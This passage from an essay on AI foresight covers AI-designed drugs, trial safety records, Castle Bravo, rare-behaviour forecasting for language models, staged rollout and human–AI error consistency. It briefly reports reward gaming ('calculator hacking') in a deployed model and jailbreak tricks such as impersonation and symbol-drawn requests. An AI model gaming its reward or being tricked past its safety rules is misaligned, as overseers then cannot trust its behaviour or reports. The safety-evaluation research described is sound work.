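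Zasocitinib is better evidence that computers can design a good molecule than that they can discover how a disease works. A rival pill that acts on the same protein was already on the market, so Takeda knew that blocking this protein helps people with psoriasis. People also dispute the "AI" label, because Nimbus, the company that discovered the drug, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations.

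Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, is a harder test because AI chose the target as well as the molecule. Nobody had linked the target to scarring before. In a 12-week phase II trial, patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out an average of 98 ml more air than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 ml less, according to *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Emerging Pharmaceutical Technologies*. Insilico Medicine (2026), the drug's developer, announced its first phase III patient in September. Each patient will take the drug or a placebo for a year, and the trial's lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well.

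Trial results also lag behind the technology. Rentosertib entered human trials in 2022, so its phase III results will be for a drug designed before the current generation of AI. Today's systems may be much better at predicting which drugs work, but it will be several years before most of the drugs they design have been tested in patients.

Some companies now use AI to forecast the trials themselves, as researchers have done with social experiments. KSL reports that BioinvestGPT, a Danish start-up, gave Reuters its predictions for several closely watched drug trials before the results came out. It was right about five of the first six, including the failure of a muscular dystrophy drug that Novartis expected to earn $5 billion a year at its peak. It wrongly predicted success for pelacarsen. Coin tosses would get at least five of six right about 11% of the time, so the result is encouraging,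 but six trials are too few to establish a track record.

### Ineffective drugs and harmful ones

The 90% attrition rate for new drugs doesn't measure how often they hurt people, because many fail for doing nothing useful and companies abandon others for commercial reasons. *Phase II and phase III failures: 2013–2015* (Harrison, 2016) attributes 52% of the failures with a known reason to lack of effect and 24% to safety problems. A drug that does nothing in phase II is a failed prediction, but it isn't a surprise harm like the damage caused by introducing cane toads.

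The leukaemia drug SGR-2921 did cause harm. Its developer, the American company Schrödinger, designs drugs with physics-based simulations and machine learning. SGR-2921 blocked CDC7, a protein that cells use to copy their DNA. In the laboratory, it had worked against leukaemia cells taken from patients, both alone and with other drugs (American Pharmaceutical Review, *Schrödinger Ends Leukemia Treatment Development Program*). Schrödinger's executives had said the data suggested a "favorable, differentiated profile with best-in-class potential" (Fierce Biotech, *Schrödinger abandons CDC7 inhibitor after therapy is linked to 2 patient deaths*).

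In August 2025 Schrödinger stopped developing its blood cancer drug because it appeared to have contributed to two deaths in the phase I trial. Beaney (2025), in *Schrödinger ends development of blood cancer drug after patient deaths*, reports that both patients had taken the drug on its own. Their leukaemia had returned or resisted earlier treatment, so they were already very ill and the drug may not have been the only cause of death. Some patients had seemed to benefit, but Schrödinger concluded that the drug would be difficult to develop even in combination with other drugs, as the company had originally planned.

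Schrödinger's software had also helped Nimbus to design zasocitinib. Similar modelling therefore contributed to one of the field's best results and one of its worst. The modelling could fit a molecule to either protein, but researchers knew much more about the effects of blocking the psoriasis target in patients than about the effects of blocking the leukaemia target.

Attrition figures leave out harms that people discover after approval. Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed all 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017) reports that 32% of them had at least one new safety event over a median of 11.7 years. The 123 events were three withdrawals from the market, 61 boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a drug's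 label) and 59 other safety announcements.

As with pest control, the rate depends heavily on how severe a harm must be to count. Nearly a third of the medicines later needed a new warning about a risk, but only three of the 222 (1.4%) were withdrawn for safety reasons. A new warning usually means doctors should use a medicine more carefully, not that it does more harm than good.

The median time from approval to the first safety event was 4.2 years. Most of the main trials behind approvals have fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to MDedge. A six-month trial will miss a harm that takes two years to develop, however many patients take part.

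### Did prediction fail, or did testing work?

This record can be read as a failure of prediction. About 40% of the drugs that reach phase III fail there, even though drug companies have a strong incentive to abandon doomed drugs early. The industry spends some $140 billion a year on human trials, according to KSL, so a company with a model that could reliably identify the failures in advance would save a great deal of money by using it.

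On another reading, the trials worked, because they revealed harms while few people were taking the drug. Suppose a new drug kills one patient in 20. In a trial with 40 patients, it would kill about two, and the developer would probably stop. If doctors gave the same drug to 100,000 people without a trial first, it would kill about 5,000. Phase I trials usually start with a few people on low doses, and raise the dose only when the earlier patients have done well.

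Both readings are right, because prediction and testing reduce different parts of expected harm. In the formula H = N × p × s, good prediction lowers p, the chance that an action does unanticipated harm. Staged testing doesn't change p at first, but it keeps N, the number of actions, small until researchers have measured p. Better modelling has lowered p for some kinds of failure, such as poor absorption, but most of the protection against dangerous new drugs still comes from keeping N small.

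The safety record after approval fits this explanation. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) reports that new safety problems were more common among drugs that the FDA had approved close to its deadline or through its accelerated route, which allows approval on earlier and less direct evidence of benefit. These drugs may have been riskier to begin with, since the accelerated route is for serious diseases, so the comparison doesn't prove that more testing would have prevented the problems. More testing also makes patients wait longer for the drugs that work.

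This record suggests that precedents of unintended harm remain relevant to AI even when the AI system has excellent models. Drug companies with strong incentives and good scientists still needed to try each drug on a few people first. An AI system that acted at full scale because its simulations looked good would skip the small trials that limited the harm from many drug failures. If its operators introduced its actions in stages, they would get much of the same protection but still miss harms that are rare or slow to appear.

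### Weather forecasting as a counterexample

One objection is that the human body is unusually hard to model, so drugs make foresight look worse than it is in other fields. Weather forecasting supports this objection. In September 1938, a hurricane killed about 600 people in New England and on Long Island. The US Weather Bureau had expected it to turn out to sea, and most people had almost no warning. In 2012, European forecasters predicted about a week ahead that Hurricane Sandy would turn west and hit the American coast.

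*The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) found that forecasts three to ten days ahead had been gaining about a day per decade, so a six-day forecast was as good as a five-day forecast ten years earlier. According to *Advances in weather prediction* (Alley, Emanuel and Zhang, 2019), three-day forecasts of a hurricane's path had become more accurate than one-day forecasts were 40 years before. Chaos limits how far ahead forecasts can go, but within that limit better modelling has greatly reduced the number of deadly surprises.

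Weather forecasters had advantages that drug developers lack. Physicists worked out the main equations for the movement of air in the 19th century, and much of the later progress came from solving them faster and measuring the starting conditions better. Nobody has equivalent equations for Alzheimer's disease. A weather centre that issues two ten-day forecasts a day makes about 7,300 in a decade, and can check each one against thousands of measurements within days. A drug company may wait ten years to learn whether its idea about a single disease was right. Drug developers also have to predict the effects of putting something new into the body, whereas forecasters predict weather that they don't change.

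However, some parts of biology are easier to understand than others. In an afternoon, chemists can measure how liver enzymes break down a compound, and they can repeat the test on thousands of others. Modelling removed most of the surprises in this area in the 1990s, and AI's gains in phase I are largely of the same kind. Researchers can measure whether a drug slows a disease over several years only a few times in a career, and there the surprises have continued. Cheap and frequent feedback therefore seems to matter at least as much as the subject being studied.

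AI systems will differ in how quickly they get feedback on their predictions. A system that sets insulin doses gets each patient's blood sugar readings within hours, so its predictions can improve as weather forecasts did. A system that selects healthy people to take a new pill for the next twenty years will have to wait as long as drug companies do for evidence of whether its choices were right.

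## Why might new situations defeat good foresight?

Quick feedback should make an insulin-dosing system very good at treating its usual patients. Its record is much weaker evidence about how it would treat someone with a rare tumour of the pancreas, or what it would do in the week a supplier changed the strength of the insulin. Pessimists about AI accidents think such distribution shifts will cause serious harm even if the AI is highly capable. The AI's model of the world may omit something important, and its tests may not include the dangerous cases. When it searches for a good plan, it may favour plans it has overrated, and it may act thousands of times before anyone notices a problem.

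### Models that leave something out

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll. The designers expected an explosion of five to six megatons and got 15, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo* (2014). About 60% of the lithium in the bomb's fuel was lithium-7, which the designers had treated as inert. Fast neutrons from the explosion split the lithium-7 and produced extra fuel for fusion. Fallout overexposed about 665 islanders to radiation and killed one of the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

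The famous lithium mistake probably wasn't what endangered the islanders. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore*, a history based on official records, report that the designers' calculated upper limit allowed for 15 megatons. The organisers based the safety rules for people on the upper limit and used the expected yield only to protect equipment. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, assumed an even higher limit when deciding how far away to keep aircraft, which may have saved lives.

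The fallout forecast had no such margin, and it did not properly allow for radioactive debris falling from the stratosphere. At the midnight briefing before Bravo, commanders specifically considered the inhabited atoll of Rongelap and concluded that no fallout should reach it. A seven-megaton test later in the same series produced a cloud about as large as Bravo's, so Kunkle and Ristvet think Bravo would have contaminated the islands even at its expected yield. Kunkle worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, but on their account the organisers are still responsible for a bad forecast.

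Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use Castle Bravo to show that experts can leave something vital out of a model even when they know the stakes are high. They argue that a calculated risk is only the chance of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

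Suppose a safety report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. If the report's argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, the overall chance is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. One influential safety analysis for the Brookhaven particle collider used an argument with about 30 steps to put the risk at less than two in a billion per year. Even if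 each step had only a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing one. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out, when the collider had been running for five years, that the analysis had overlooked survival bias.

An AI system that relies on one model for many decisions also concentrates this risk, because a flaw in the model affects every decision. Suppose the system takes a million actions and calculates a one-in-a-billion chance of harm for each. If the calculation is right, the expected number of harmful actions is 0.001. With the same allowance for a flaw as before, the expected number is about one. That average combines a 99.9% chance of almost no harm with a 0.1% chance of about a thousand harmful actions.

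A flawed argument can overestimate a middling risk as easily as underestimate it, but when the calculated risk is one in a billion, the true risk can be only slightly lower and could be far higher. A more serious problem with the formula is that nobody knows how likely disaster is when the argument fails. If that chance is one in a million rather than one in a thousand, the total risk is only two in a billion. Ord and colleagues admit that this quantity is the hardest to estimate, so their formula shows that tiny calculated risks are unreliable but not how large the real risks are.

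The best remedy is to have several independent arguments for safety. If three arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that all three are flawed is one in a million. Physicists who assessed the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva used this approach. They first argued that any tiny black holes the collider made should evaporate. Black holes that didn't evaporate should also be unable to lose their electric charge, and natural collisions would already have revealed any danger from charged black holes. If both arguments failed, any black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

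An AI system could easily produce such arguments, but arguments from one model may all miss the same flaw. A second model, a physical experiment or a human expert would be a better check. A safety margin can also protect against a flaw that nobody has found, as Ogle's did for the aircraft crews, but only if someone applies it to the right quantity.

### Tests that miss the dangerous cases

Developers can also test a system directly instead of relying on theory. Suppose it does no harm in 3,000 independent trials. As with the weed-control releases, the 95% upper limit is about 3 ÷ n, where n is the number of trials, so the system's rate of harm could still be as high as one in 1,000. At that rate, a million actions would include about 1,000 harmful ones. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a billion would take about three billion trials without harm.

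Even this limit assumes that real use resembles the tests. Suppose 2% of real cases are of a kind the testers left out, and the system does harm in 10% of them. The overall rate of harm is then at least 0.2%, twice the supposed limit.

Several research groups have tried to get more information from each test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how close a model came to bad behaviour as well as whether it behaved badly. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still have a small chance of answering it on another attempt. They estimated this chance for each test prompt and tracked how the highest estimates rose as the number of prompts grew.

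In this method, the logarithm of the highest chance of a bad answer from any one prompt shrinks towards zero by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a one-in-100-million chance of a bad answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The logarithm has halved, from -8 to -4. If the pattern continues, the riskiest of 10,000 prompts will have a 1% chance and the riskiest of 100,000 a 10% chance. A developer could therefore forecast bad answers before seeing any.

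Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual result. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. They studied requests for dangerous chemistry and choices such as seeking power, rather than accidents, but the sampling problem is the same. But their test prompts and "deployment" prompts came from the same source, so the results don't show how well the method works under distribution shift.

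*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines what happens when real use includes a rare kind of input that the tests lack. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to misbehave, a million test prompts will almost certainly contain none, while ten billion real prompts will contain about 100. A forecast based on ordinary prompts will then tend to be too low. Schwarzer and Niekum found this with real user prompts marked as toxic. For all 11 models they tested, the method underestimated the highest chance that a reply would start with an offensive word.

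If a model's behaviour on common inputs carries no information about its behaviour on rare ones, a better forecaster won't help. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore retrained models to fail more predictably. In one experiment, they told a language model never to reveal a password. In another, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding rare traps. Retraining cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in the password game and 14 in the trap game, without making the worst failures more likely. These settings are simple, and the method needs a large set of training inputs. It would probably help less with dangers unlike anything in that set.

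*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that rewording a harmful request without changing its meaning can change the chance of a harmful reply, so a result for one wording is a poor guide to a model's general behaviour. Estimates from many requests together accurately predicted the risk on new ones.

The most realistic recent test comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an older model, removed the last reply and had the new model write a replacement. They then compared the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies with the rates after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

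Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, the one release where the researchers fixed their forecasts before seeing the results, the simulation was no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model. It did beat that assumption for eight of the 11 behaviours that changed most.

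The largest error was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward first seen in an earlier model. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the real one, such as tools that behaved differently. Changes in what users asked for mattered much less. If the test environment had been a perfect copy, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

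That gives optimists some support, because engineers can improve a test environment more easily than they can predict what people will ask. But it applies to chatbots whose users change gradually. A system deployed in an entirely new kind of work would have no earlier conversations to replay. The method also does not cover very rare events. The researchers set out to detect new kinds of misbehaviour only down to about three in 100,000 conversations, and something just below that threshold would still happen almost 30,000 times in a billion. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) also criticises the method for losing precision as events become rarer.

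### Failures of a kind nobody has seen

All these tests count only failures that someone has already described. Jackson and colleagues argue that nobody can specify and bound the possible failures of the leading AI systems the way engineers can for a reactor, because these systems do many kinds of work in open-ended settings.

It is still possible to estimate how often new kinds of failure will appear. I. J. Good published a method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on wartime codebreaking. It uses the number of types that have occurred exactly once:

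chance that the next incident is of a new type ≈ number of types seen once ÷ total number of incidents

Suppose a hospital network has recorded 200 incidents involving AI, and 60 of them are the only one of their type. The estimated chance that the next incident will be of a new type is 60 ÷ 200, or 30%. The reasoning is that if you removed one of the 200 incidents at random, there would be a 30% chance that none of the other 199 was of the same type.

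This makes the usual advice to leave room for the unexpected somewhat more precise. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend an ample buffer for unknown unknowns but give no formula for its size. If familiar types make up 70% of future incidents, an estimate that covers only those should be divided by 0.7, which raises it by about 43%. This assumes that new types do about as much harm per incident as familiar ones, which the formula can't be used to check because it estimates only how often new types occur, not how harmful they are.

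The result also depends on how finely people sort the incidents. Splitting "wrong dose" into "wrong dose for a child" and "wrong dose for a patient with kidney disease" will produce more types with one case. Staff may be more likely to report a strange incident than a routine one, which would inflate the estimate. But the method also assumes that future incidents arise in the same way as past ones. If the network starts using AI for surgery next year, 30% is probably too low.

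A hospital can repeat the calculation every few months. If the share of new types falls, that is evidence that staff are learning how the system fails. If the share rises suddenly, the hospital has reason to slow down, even if the total number of incidents has not changed.

### Plans that look better than they are

A capable AI system can compare far more plans than people can, which ought to help it avoid harmful ones. But if it chooses the plan with the highest estimated value, that estimate tends to be too high. Suppose a system compares 100 plans that are all worthless, and its estimate of each plan's value contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The errors average zero, but the highest estimate will typically be about 2.5. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006.

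| Worthless plans compared | Average apparent value of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

More searching therefore makes the disappointment worse. The bias also affects estimates of danger, since the plan with the lowest estimated risk is likely to be one whose risk the system has underestimated. Drug companies face the same problem when they screen thousands of compounds and develop the one with the best laboratory score. This may be one reason so many promising candidates fail in trials.

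Real plans aren't all worthless, and then searching does help. Suppose the plans' true values vary around zero with standard deviation t, and the errors have standard deviation e. If both follow bell curves, the best estimate of a plan's true value is

score × t² ÷ (t² + e²)

If t and e are both 1, this halves every score. The best of 100 plans will score about 3.5 but be worth about 1.8. The system should still choose that plan, because it is much better than the average one, but it shouldn't expect or promise a result of 3.5.

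The correction changes the choice when some estimates are less reliable than others, which is likely when some plans are unfamiliar. Suppose a familiar plan scores 2 with an error of 1, and a novel plan scores 6 with an error of 3. After correction, the familiar plan scores 1 and the novel one 0.6. A system that ignored the difference in reliability would choose the novel plan, and the more widely it searched, the more often it would choose such plans.

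So a system can correct for the optimizer's curse if it knows how uncertain its estimates are. The well-calibrated ranges in Vivalt's tests of AI forecasts are encouraging, but those tests covered fairly ordinary interventions. In an unfamiliar situation, a system may also misjudge the size of its own errors. If it treated the novel plan's error as 1 instead of 3, the formula would value that plan at 3 and recommend it. The underlying difficulty, as Ord and colleagues point out, is that no one can fully account within an argument for the possibility that the argument itself is flawed. A simple precaution is to require better evidence for an unusual plan than for a familiar one, though this will sometimes mean rejecting a good idea.

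### Harm before the first warning

However a mistake arises, the damage depends on how often the system repeats it before someone finds out. If a system takes r actions a day, each with a chance p of harm, and it takes D days to notice the first harmful one, the expected number of further harmful actions in the meantime is

r × D × p

| | Actions per day | Chance of harm | Delay | Further harmful actions |
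|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 30 days | 0.3 |
| AI | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 30 days | 30 |
| AI with faster monitoring | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 7 hours | about 0.3 |

In this example, the AI is ten times safer per action but does a hundred times as much further harm before the warning. Better monitoring can offset this if the delay falls by the same factor. But even a short delay can be expensive, as it was for Knight Capital.

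The argument from speed depends on what delays detection. If a harm shows up at once but looks like bad luck until staff have seen, say, five similar cases, about five people suffer harm whether that takes a year or an hour. Speed does much more damage when each harm takes a fixed time to appear. If a drug combination causes kidney failure after six months, a system that prescribes it a thousand times as often will have harmed a thousand times as many people by the time the first one falls ill.

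Copies of an AI system can also share what they learn. Suppose 1,000 doctors each prescribe a dangerous combination of drugs once before learning to avoid it, harming 1,000 patients. If AI copies meet the same situation ten times a day between them and are corrected one day after the first case, they harm only about 11. Doctors also read safety warnings, so the real gap would be smaller, but sharing corrections is still a considerable advantage of AI over human professionals. This advantage depends on someone recognising the cause of the harm, and the correction may introduce a new mistake that would reach every copy just as quickly.

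Monitoring might give a warning before any harm occurs. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking how close a model comes to bad behaviour while people are using it, and forecasting how much longer it can run at low risk. Because the data come from actual use, this method would be less vulnerable to distribution shift than tests before release, but it works only for behaviour that someone has decided to measure.

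Even when nobody knows what to measure, operators can expand in stages, as drug developers do. Suppose a new treatment policy seriously harms one patient in 1,000. If a hospital network applies it to 100,000 patients at once, about 100 are seriously harmed. If the network instead starts with 100 patients, then treats 1,000, 10,000 and finally 100,000, waiting for results after each stage and stopping at the first sign of harm, about four are harmed on average. The three waits between stages take three days in total if harm appears within a day, but 120 years if it takes 40 years to appear, as mesothelioma from asbestos can. Staging also doesn't help with an action that can't be divided or reversed.

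Small steps can also miss a danger that appears only at full scale. Months before Castle Bravo, scientists predicted the fallout from the planned bombs by scaling up measurements from a 1.1-kiloton explosion in the Nevada desert. The resulting map showed the inhabited islands far from any hazardous fallout. But the cloud from such a small explosion doesn't reach the stratosphere, so the measurements could not have revealed the process that contaminated Rongelap. According to Kunkle and Ristvet, the planners knew that wet coral and complex Pacific winds were very different from conditions in Nevada, and they had little confidence in the extrapolation.

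An AI system that orders stock for shops could have a similar problem. In a trial at one shop, it might sensibly buy extra whenever a supplier seemed likely to run short. If every shop used it, they would all buy extra on the same day and cause the shortage that each was trying to avoid. A gradual expansion could reveal this in time, but only if someone monitored the supplier's stock as well as the shops.

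## Do AI systems make the same mistakes as people?

Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that AI needs new safeguards because it goes wrong in different ways from people. They give examples of safeguards built around human error. Casinos rotate their dealers because people make mistakes when they do one task for too long. Hospital staff write on the limb that needs surgery, and they count the instruments afterwards in case one is still inside the patient. Operators who monitor an AI system have to decide what to look for, and most of what they know about mistakes comes from watching people.

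Historical precedents record people's misjudgements, so their value as a guide to AI accidents depends partly on whether AI systems make the same mistakes. If AI systems err on the same cases as people, history is a good guide to where they will go wrong, but human reviewers will miss many of the errors because they would have made the same ones. If AI systems err on different cases, history is a worse guide and human reviewers are more useful.

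### Error consistency

Two observers can be equally accurate and still fail on entirely different cases. Error consistency is how far they fail on the same cases, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. Researchers usually measure it with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here "agreement" means that both observers are right or both are wrong. Suppose two doctors read the same X-rays and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 64% of the X-rays and both wrong on 4%, so they will agree on 68% by chance. If they actually agree on 84%, kappa is

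(0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

Kappa is 0 when the two being compared fail together no more often than they would by chance, and 1 when they fail on exactly the same cases.

Kappa matters a great deal when one observer's job is to catch the other's errors. In the example, both doctors are wrong on 4% of X-rays if kappa is 0, but on 12% if it is 0.5. More generally, if both observers have the error rate e, the share of one observer's errors that the other also makes is

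e + kappa × (1 − e)

If two readers each have an error rate of 1%, the second catches 99 in 100 of the first reader's errors when kappa is 0, but only about half when kappa is 0.5.

A low kappa isn't always reassuring, because kappa can't reach 1 when one observer is more accurate than the other. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time and an AI system 95% of the time. If the doctor is also wrong on every case the AI gets wrong, kappa is only about 0.35, even though the doctor couldn't correct any of the AI's mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) points out that kappa also counts two wrong answers as agreement even if the answers are different.

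### Distorted pictures

Much of the research on error consistency uses pictures. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) compared people with image-recognition models on photographs that earlier researchers had blurred, covered in noise or altered in other ways. Both had to sort each photograph into one of 16 categories of object, such as bear or bicycle. Xu and colleagues grouped the distortions by how much they reduced people's accuracy, and set aside those so severe that people were only guessing.

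When people misidentified pictures, their errors resembled other people's more than almost any model's. The models with the most consistently human-like errors had learned from pictures and text together.

High accuracy did not make a model's errors human-like. Vision transformers, a common modern design, were often at least as accurate as the other models, but on mildly distorted pictures their errors were the least like people's. Convolutional networks, an older design, made more human-like errors on those pictures, but their error consistency with people fell almost to zero under severe blur or noise. A model whose errors look human-like in ordinary conditions can therefore fail quite differently in unusual ones, when reviewers most need to know what to expect.

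Some of the difference between AI and human mistakes comes from what people can see rather than how they think. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, blurred the pictures before giving them to one model. The model's error consistency with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37, which halved the remaining gap between model–human and human–human agreement. The people had seen each picture for only a fifth of a second, too briefly to pick up much fine detail, so the model had been using detail that they probably missed.

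Both studies tested specialised image models, many of them several years old, so their figures may not apply to today's general-purpose systems. But the studies do show that an AI system can fail on different cases from people because it has different information, and giving both the same information may make their errors more similar.

### Wrong answers to puzzles

*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for reasoning. It uses puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The study compares answers from more than 1,700 people with those of two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B. People solved about 60% of the puzzles on a first attempt, Qwen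 solved 81%, and GPT-OSS solved between 25% and 72% across three levels of reasoning effort.

LeGris and colleagues looked for the mistaken rule behind each wrong answer. They started from a short computer program that solved the puzzle correctly, had another language model change a few lines, and kept the altered program only if it reproduced the wrong answer. They found such a program for about half of people's errors and for 51% to 63% of the models' errors.

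In one puzzle, the solver has to colour the odd shape out red and the other shapes blue. The most common wrong answer was to colour the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two examples but not the third. The mistaken rules of both people and models tended to be simpler than the right one, and a substantial minority fitted some of the examples but not all. The most common fault was basing the rule on the wrong feature, which accounted for 45% of the explained human errors and 43% to 64% of the models'.

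However, people and models often failed on different puzzles. Each model's success rates across the puzzles correlated with people's at only 0.30 to 0.34, but with other models' at 0.49 to 0.82. Three of the four model versions were GPT-OSS with different amounts of reasoning, which probably explains some of the agreement between models.

So a reviewer who saw one of these AI mistakes would probably recognise the type, but couldn't tell from a puzzle's apparent difficulty where to look for mistakes. Precedents also seem to help people recognise types of mistake, but not predict where AI systems will make them. For example, the planners who brought the cane toad to Queensland generalised too quickly from one encouraging report. AI systems may well do the same, but not necessarily on the problems that misled people.

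The method probably makes errors look more human-like than they are. It leaves about half of the wrong answers unexplained, probably including the strangest ones. It also replaces lines of the correct program without adding any, so it tends to miss mistaken rules that are more complicated than the right one.

### Strange errors and inherited ones

Schneier and Sanders put more weight on the strange errors. People usually make mistakes at the edge of what they know, so someone who fails one calculus problem will probably fail others, and will often say "I don't know". People also make more mistakes, fairly predictably, when they are tired or distracted. According to Schneier and Sanders, a language model might be as likely to say that cabbages eat goats as to get a calculus question wrong, and would sound equally confident both times. If so, testing a model on hard questions won't show that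 it is safe on easy ones.

Some AI errors resemble human ones. Small changes in the wording of a question can change a model's answer, just as they can change people's answers in opinion polls. Some models remember the beginning and end of a long document better than the middle. People can get round some models' safety rules with tricks that also work on humans, such as pretending to be someone else. Other tricks, such as spelling out a dangerous request in pictures made of typed symbols, would not fool a human.

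Results since Schneier and Sanders wrote in January 2025 suggest that AI errors have become less random. In the puzzle study, the more accurate model versions made fewer errors that fitted no recognisable category. Most of the models in Vivalt's forecasting tests also gave fairly accurate estimates of their own uncertainty.

Language models learn from human writing and may pick up human biases from it. Cheung and colleagues reported in *PNAS* in 2025 that language models had a stronger preference for inaction than people did in moral dilemmas. An AI adviser with that bias would tend to cause harm by failing to do what was needed. Lists of famous blunders contain few cases of this kind, so they would give little warning of such harm.

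Evidence of inherited bias is weaker in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three language models to estimate the chance of "yes" for questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. On technology questions settled before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the models and the site's human forecasters both overestimated that chance by an average of 25 percentage points. Across five subjects, the sizes of the human and AI biases had a correlation of 0.87.

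Five subjects are too few to establish much, and the resemblance disappeared in later questions. It could also have arisen without AI systems inheriting people's bias, because Spiro measured the bias of all the forecasts against the same outcomes. If technology questions happened to resolve as "no" unusually often, all the forecasts on them would look too high.

The evidence suggests that AI systems make many human-like errors and some that no person would make. A hospital that introduces an AI dosing system should therefore keep the checks that catch doctors' errors. It should also test the system on easy cases, including ones no doctor would get wrong, because a system that handles difficult cases may still fail on easy ones.

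### Random and consistent errors

If someone asks an AI system the same question many times, it may give the same wrong answer every time or a different answer each time. Statisticians separate these two kinds of error with the formula

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how widely the answers spread around their own average. Suppose the right dose of a drug is 10 mg. One system always recommends 12 mg, and another recommends 8 mg or 12 mg with equal probability.

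| System | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Variance share | Error after averaging four answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 12 mg | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0% | 4 |
| 8 mg or 12 mg | 0 | 4 | 4 | 100% | 1 |

Both systems have the same total error on a single answer. Asking again and averaging the answers reduces the inconsistent system's error but not the consistent system's.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used versions of this formula to study how language models fail. The title refers to the theory that more intelligent systems behave less consistently, which makes it harder to describe them as pursuing a single goal. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. For most tasks they collected at least 30 answers to each question, then calculated the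 share of the error that came from variance.

The variance share was larger when a model reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could have explained this. Hägele and colleagues therefore split the answers to each question into those with more reasoning than usual and those with less. The longer answers still had a larger variance share, though their accuracy was about the same. Setting a larger reasoning budget in advance had a much smaller effect, slightly reducing the share for every model except Sonnet 4.

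The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. On easy questions, a smaller share of their error came from variance, but on the hardest questions that share stayed the same or rose, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance. They seemed to learn the goal sooner than they learned to carry out a long series of steps reliably.

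Hägele and colleagues compare failures caused by variance to industrial accidents. A plant can explode without anyone pursuing a harmful goal, even if it ran safely the day before. The researchers expect advanced AI to cause such unpredictable accidents on long, difficult tasks, and think it is less likely to consistently pursue a wrong goal. If they are right, AI accidents deserve more attention relative to misalignment than they often receive.

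But the variance share can rise without random errors becoming more common. Suppose a larger model reduces bias² from 6 to 1 and variance from 4 to 3. The variance share rises from 40% to 75%, although both kinds of error have shrunk. Someone who wants to know whether accidents will become more frequent needs the amount of variance as well as its share.

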